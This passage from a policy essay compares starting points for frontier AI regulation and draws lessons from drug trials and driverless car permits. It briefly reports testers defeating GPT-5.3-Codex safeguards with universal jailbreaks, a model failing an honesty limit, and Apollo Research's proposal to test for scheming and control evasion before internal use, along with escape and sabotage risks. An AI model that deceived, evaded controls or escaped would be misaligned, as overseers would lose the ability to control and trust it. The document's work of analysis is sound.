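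|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | After 22 days, with details after 34 | Google says so | Google's later report found no dangerous capability |
| Deep research | After 22 days | OpenAI says so | None in these disputes |
| GPT-4.1 | Never | No report to check | One company found it easier to misuse than its predecessor |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | With the model | Yes, including tests by outsiders | Testers got past some safeguards |
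| Grok Code Fast 1 | Not part of the complaint | Yes, at least for honesty | It failed xAI's own limit on lying |

Late publication does some damage even when the tests were good. For the first three weeks, when an objection would have been most useful, researchers and customers using Gemini 2.5 Pro could not examine Google's reasons for thinking it was safe.

Publishing safety results on time doesn't make a model safe. Before launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had red teamers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that defeat the safeguards on many topics. They found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours, and it got forbidden answers to roughly 78% of the test requests within 200 tries. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that such jailbreaks take skill to find and that it could detect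 and ban people who used them. Readers can dispute that decision only because OpenAI published the numbers.

### What the new laws have made public

Much of what developers report under SB 53 stays private. The California Legislature kept the summaries on internal use confidential and exempted incident reports from public records requests. The state's first yearly summary of incidents, which will be anonymized and aggregated, is not due until 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In the EU, developers send their detailed Model Reports to the AI Office. The public can therefore read the frameworks and system cards, but usually not the documents that would show whether a company followed its framework.

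Companies can also choose which promises the law will enforce. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as much less detailed than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly separated its legal document from its more detailed *Preparedness Framework*. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would now probably have to rely on the legal document.

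The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

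The attorneys general of 15 states nonetheless demanded more information from OpenAI on August 3, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), from the Iowa Attorney General's Office. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September, as the state's Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

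California sued OpenAI in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly "developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, which concern what OpenAI did before release, the period outsiders know least about.

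### What outsiders can't check

The public can see when a hosted model launches and can repeat some of its developer's tests, but it can't see when employees began using the model, which version they had or what the model was allowed to do. The little that is known about this internal use comes mostly from the companies. For example, the public knows about the internal model that OpenAI paused and later restored in 2026 only because OpenAI chose to describe it. Outsiders have no list of similar cases at companies that didn't disclose them.

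Suppose Model M's developer promises to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and publishes a complete system card on the day of the September launch. A journalist can confirm in a minute that the card was on time. To find out whether the safeguards were working in May, the journalist would need dated records, which only the developer has, of who used the model, what the model could access and which monitors were running.

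## When should obligations begin?

A duty that begins at release is easy to check but comes late. An earlier duty covers more of the danger, but the developer and the regulator know less about the model at that point. Lawmakers can choose among five main starting points or combine them.

| Duties begin | Harm they can prevent | What they miss | How a regulator would know | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
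| Before training | Theft and escapes during training | Dangers nobody foresaw | License applications, large orders for chips and power | High if projects must wait for permission |
| At a threshold during development | Harm from very powerful unfinished models | Strong models trained with less computing, abilities nobody tested for | Computing records or test results | Low below the threshold |
| At internal deployment | Sabotage, misuse by staff, flaws passed on to later models | Theft and escapes during training | Mostly from the developer or a whistleblower | Moderate, because an experiment may count as use |
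| At release | Misuse by outsiders, harm to customers | Anything that happens earlier | The launch is public | Low for unreleased work |
| Continuously, for the whole company | Poor security and management across all its models | Dangerous models from smaller developers | Company accounts | None for small groups, constant for large companies |

### Before training

Some supporters of licensing want developers to get permission before they train a frontier model. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, suggested a government license for wide deployment and possibly for development. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a system in which a company would sometimes need a regulator's approval to develop a product as well as to sell it.

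*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a reason for obligations to begin this early. A drug that fails in development usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but someone could steal a shelved AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell don't endorse licensing, but they ask whether approval should cover large training runs, or even the data centers where developers train and store models.

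Officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to rely on predictions and might block a useful project or approve a dangerous one. A license could instead cover the developer's premises, where isolation, monitoring and protection against theft can be in place and inspected before training. US rules on dangerous pathogens work roughly like this. As *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes, a laboratory must register with the health department before it may possess the Ebola virus, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies.

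A company that accepted such limits alone would fall behind its competitors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) therefore proposes that halts to training and release take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up. According to the paper, unwilling companies will comply only if the law makes them, through licensing, compulsory reports and penalties. The US government is unlikely to do this soon. In July 2026, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

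### At a threshold during development

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes a mainly practical case for computing thresholds. Among models of a given type, those trained with more computing are usually more capable, and computing is fairly easy to measure and verify. The largest training runs also cost so much that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

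The connection between training compute and ability has weakened. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Models of this kind improve when they compute for longer before answering, which adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it compared counts training compute, and none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

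Even the training total is open to dispute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems for it. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the practice problems count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs that developers must restart and about models that keep learning while people use them.

Defenders of a threshold can reply that it only has to tell regulators which models to examine, and that regulators can adjust it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government's AI testing center to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date.

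If obligations begin when a model is found to have dangerous abilities, developers have a reason not to look for them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring outsiders to test models on a fixed schedule, so that developers would gain nothing by avoiding tests. This would work only for abilities that somebody knows how to test, and a model's abilities are hardest to measure while it is still in training.

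### At internal deployment

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes a detailed proposal for governing AI companies' internal use of their own models. Before giving staff access to a highly advanced model, a company would test whether the model schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and whether it could get around their controls. The results would determine who could use the model and for what. For example, security researchers might get full access and sales staff little or none. The company might also limit how much critical code the model could write by itself.

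Under this system, an internal team would test the model and write a report, and an oversight board would decide whether staff could use it. Apollo Research prefers a board of outside experts and suggests that government officials might join it once models affect national security. Selected officials would also receive a system card before internal use began, and the company would prepare emergency plans with the government.

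Apollo Research addressed these proposals to companies, and acknowledges that an outside board can fail if someone else can overrule or dissolve it. Other industries have mandatory versions. For example, before a US company tests a new chemical with a few customers, it must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. Its application states the maximum quantity and number of people who may be exposed.

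Critics can object that internal use and research are often the same activity. A model that runs experiments for its developer is doing valuable work while the developer learns how to improve it. Kwon and Casper warn that rules covering too much of this activity could discourage useful experiments, while a broad exemption would be easy to abuse. They suggest looking at what the model does instead of what the company calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the model's work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. An engineer who tries a model on copied files for an afternoon, with the usual safeguards on, would meet none of these conditions.

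### At release

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for a regulator, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI deployment. Three years later, Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Control over release gives a regulator a lot of leverage. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), drug companies have a strong reason to obey the law because they can't sell a drug without approval, whereas big technology companies can treat fines as a budget item. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company will need approval for its next product too, so it benefits from keeping the regulator's trust.

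The same power can be used arbitrarily. In July 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute criticized the US government's informal vetting of new models, after Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks and OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Nobody knew what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Publishing a standard would address much of this criticism.

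A safety check at release would not help with the months before it, and a strict one could make that period longer. A company that couldn't sell its best model could still use it to design the next one. Kwon and Casper argue that if oversight concentrates on release, the most capable systems may stay inside companies.

### The whole company, all the time

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. In their example, the rules would apply to any company that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They leave open both the spending threshold and the duties, which could range from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

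They argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a spy steal a valuable training method or fail to vet its staff. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Financial regulators supervise whole companies for a similar reason, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next.

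This approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk, whatever it called that decision.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that this would be easy to spot.

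Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. This can happen quickly. Two students copied the full-size GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that the biggest developers would still create distinctive risks that need attention, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. Company-based rules could therefore cover OpenAI and Google well and still miss a small group retraining a powerful open model.

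Continuous supervision also requires many staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes an alternative in which an industry body, supervised by an agency, writes and enforces rules for all frontier developers. Critics expect companies to capture such a body, while defenders think careful governance design could prevent this.

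### Three gaps, and what it would cost to close them

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the existing rules on internal deployment: unclear scope, one-time assessment of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. They don't recommend a single solution, and each of their options has a drawback.

Lawmakers could make the scope clearer by using the tests of function described above or by setting a threshold for the total computing a company uses to run a model internally. A regulator can't easily verify what a model does. Computing is easier to check, but it may not track danger. For example, a model that summarizes a million meetings would use a lot of computing, while one that changed a single line in the company's monitoring software might use almost none and could do more harm.

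For systems that keep changing, a rule could require a new assessment after certain events, such as a worrying test result, a new kind of high-stakes use or a series of incidents. Someone would have to keep the list of events up to date, and a company could train its models to pass the tests. The alternative is continuous oversight, with detailed logs, visits by inspectors and perhaps automated monitoring. This would catch gradual changes, but it would cost more and need inspectors who understand what they are seeing.

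The information gap is the hardest to close because a regulator usually has to show that a company is covered before it can demand information, but may need that information to show it. Compulsory registration, as in New York's law, identifies the companies but not their models.

Kwon and Casper suggest adding the underlying test data and methods to California's confidential summaries. The government would need secure facilities and expert staff to protect trade secrets, as it already has in banking and nuclear power. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind of information, some of which could go into private reports instead of public system cards.

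These obligations won't work if companies can safely ignore them. Kwon and Casper list possible penalties, including fines that grow with revenue, a ban on releases until the company's internal practices comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. The ban is probably the most persuasive for a company that depends on sales. But a regulator has to discover a violation before it can impose any penalty, so protecting employees who report violations is essential.

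### Would early rules hold back research?

Requiring a license to train AI models would be hardest on groups without lawyers. A university team might spend months on an application for an experiment that takes a week, and an open-source project may have no legal entity that could apply. High thresholds, such as 10^26 operations or $1 billion in spending, prevent most of these problems.

Academics could still suffer indirectly. Many depend on weights that companies publish, because they can't train such models themselves. If early rules made companies responsible for everything outsiders later did with a model, some companies would stop publishing weights. That would be a loss, although it might be the right outcome for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

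US chemicals law shows that a research exemption doesn't have to remove every duty. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a company that makes small quantities of a new substance solely for research and development can skip the usual notice to the EPA, but it must still use the information it has to assess the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance.

The other worry about early rules is that lawmakers will write them before anyone understands the risks. o1-mini, for example, appeared around the time of the veto of California's SB 1047, which relied on training compute. A detailed rule written in 2024 might now require tests for the wrong dangers. But waiting for certainty is also a problem, because companies hold much of the evidence and don't have to share it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that early regulation should mainly help the public and the government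 learn what the risks are.

An early duty can also be light. A developer could write a notice of a planned training run in an afternoon, while waiting for a license could delay the run for months. Duties to keep records, report escapes and protect weights are less likely to go out of date than a list of required tests, because they don't depend on knowing which ability will prove dangerous.

Some libertarian critics would rely on lawsuits and existing law instead of special triggers. Carpenter and Ezell point out that medicine has both lawsuits and regulatory approval. Courts can compensate people after an injury, but compensation is a poor substitute for preventing a mass-casualty attack.

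### Drug trials: more people at each step

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it submits its plans and earlier results to the FDA. The agency has 30 days to review them and can impose a clinical hold that delays the trial. It can also stop a trial already under way, as FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* explains.

The first phase of a drug's clinical trials usually involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly a test for harmful effects. The second may include several hundred patients, and the third between 300 and 3,000. The company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug, and its own trials supply most of the evidence for that decision.

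Testing in phases limits how many people an early mistake can hurt, but it can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular side effect, the FDA can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Among a million later patients, that could still mean almost 1,000 cases.

Drug companies often promise to do further studies after approval, when the regulator has less leverage. Research cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that for drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later. An AI regulator that wants more testing after release would be wise to make continued permission depend on the results.

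### Driverless cars: one permit to test, another to deploy

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer of ordinary cars must now complete 50,000 miles in each of the two test phases before it can apply for deployment. It must also submit a safety case, which the DMV evaluates.

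Meeting the mileage requirement is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that a vehicle will avoid rare disasters. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. A driverless car with ten times that death rate would still have about a 99% chance of completing 100,000 miles without killing anyone. The safety case therefore has to supply much of the evidence, and according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), it must cover at least 14 areas. The DMV can refuse or revoke a permit because of "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define.

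California used an earlier version of this system against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Twenty-two days later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing unsafe performance and misrepresentation of safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision.

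Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, as CBS News noted. The DMV could therefore stop the dangerous activity without ending the research.

However, the permits didn't prevent the collision. San Francisco had asked another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to impose safety requirements before allowing driverless services to expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). When two agencies share responsibility, one can permit an expansion that the other later has to reverse.

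### What carries over to general-purpose models

| | Drug in a trial | Driverless car | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Treating a certain condition | Driving in approved places and conditions | Almost anything users ask |
| Countable exposure | Number of participants | Miles driven | Users, replies and running agents, none of them a full measure |
| Stable product | Usually the same substance throughout | Some changes need a new permission | Weights, tools and safeguards can all change within weeks |
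| Who is at risk | Mostly volunteers | Passengers and people nearby | Users, and anyone whose systems the model can reach |
| Can a regulator stop it? | Yes | Yes | Yes if the developer hosts it and the regulator knows, but not after the weights are public |

The biggest obstacle to approving AI models the way drugs are approved is that they have no defined use. A trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but no trial can show that Model M is safe for everything people might ask of it. A regulator could instead approve a particular setup, such as coding without internet access, and require a new application before the developer adds internet access or customers. This would give developers much less flexibility than they have now, so it makes most sense for the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

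Limits on exposure partly carry over to AI. A regulator could cap a limited release at 50 firms and set an end date, much as the EPA does with trials of new chemicals. But Model M's developer might have 20 engineers who run 10,000 agents between them. This would look like a tiny experiment if the regulator counted only users, so it would also have to limit how many agents run and what they can access.

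California has a useful approach to products that change. It requires manufacturers to get a modified permit if they make any of seven listed changes, such as altering the level of automation or operating on different days. Covington notes that this can bring further mileage and safety requirements. A list for AI models might include further training above a set amount, access to new tools and the removal of safeguards. Such a list would make it harder for developers to call every change minor. To catch many small changes that add up, the rule would have to count all changes since the last assessment.

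Regulators would also find it harder to notice that something had gone wrong. The Cruise collision happened on a city street, so the company could hide some details but not the event. A model that escapes from a test may leave evidence only in its developer's logs and the systems it breaks into.

The order of the phases doesn't fit AI neatly either. Drug trials and driverless car permits begin with the conditions that should limit harm most, and expose more people later. When California sent Cruise back to testing with a safety driver, the risk on the road fell. If a regulator withdrew Model M from the public while letting engineers keep using a version with fewer safeguards and access to the company's code, outsiders could no longer misuse it, but the risk of sabotage or escape would remain. Step-by-step permission for AI would therefore have to start with isolated testing and require separate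 approval for internal use.
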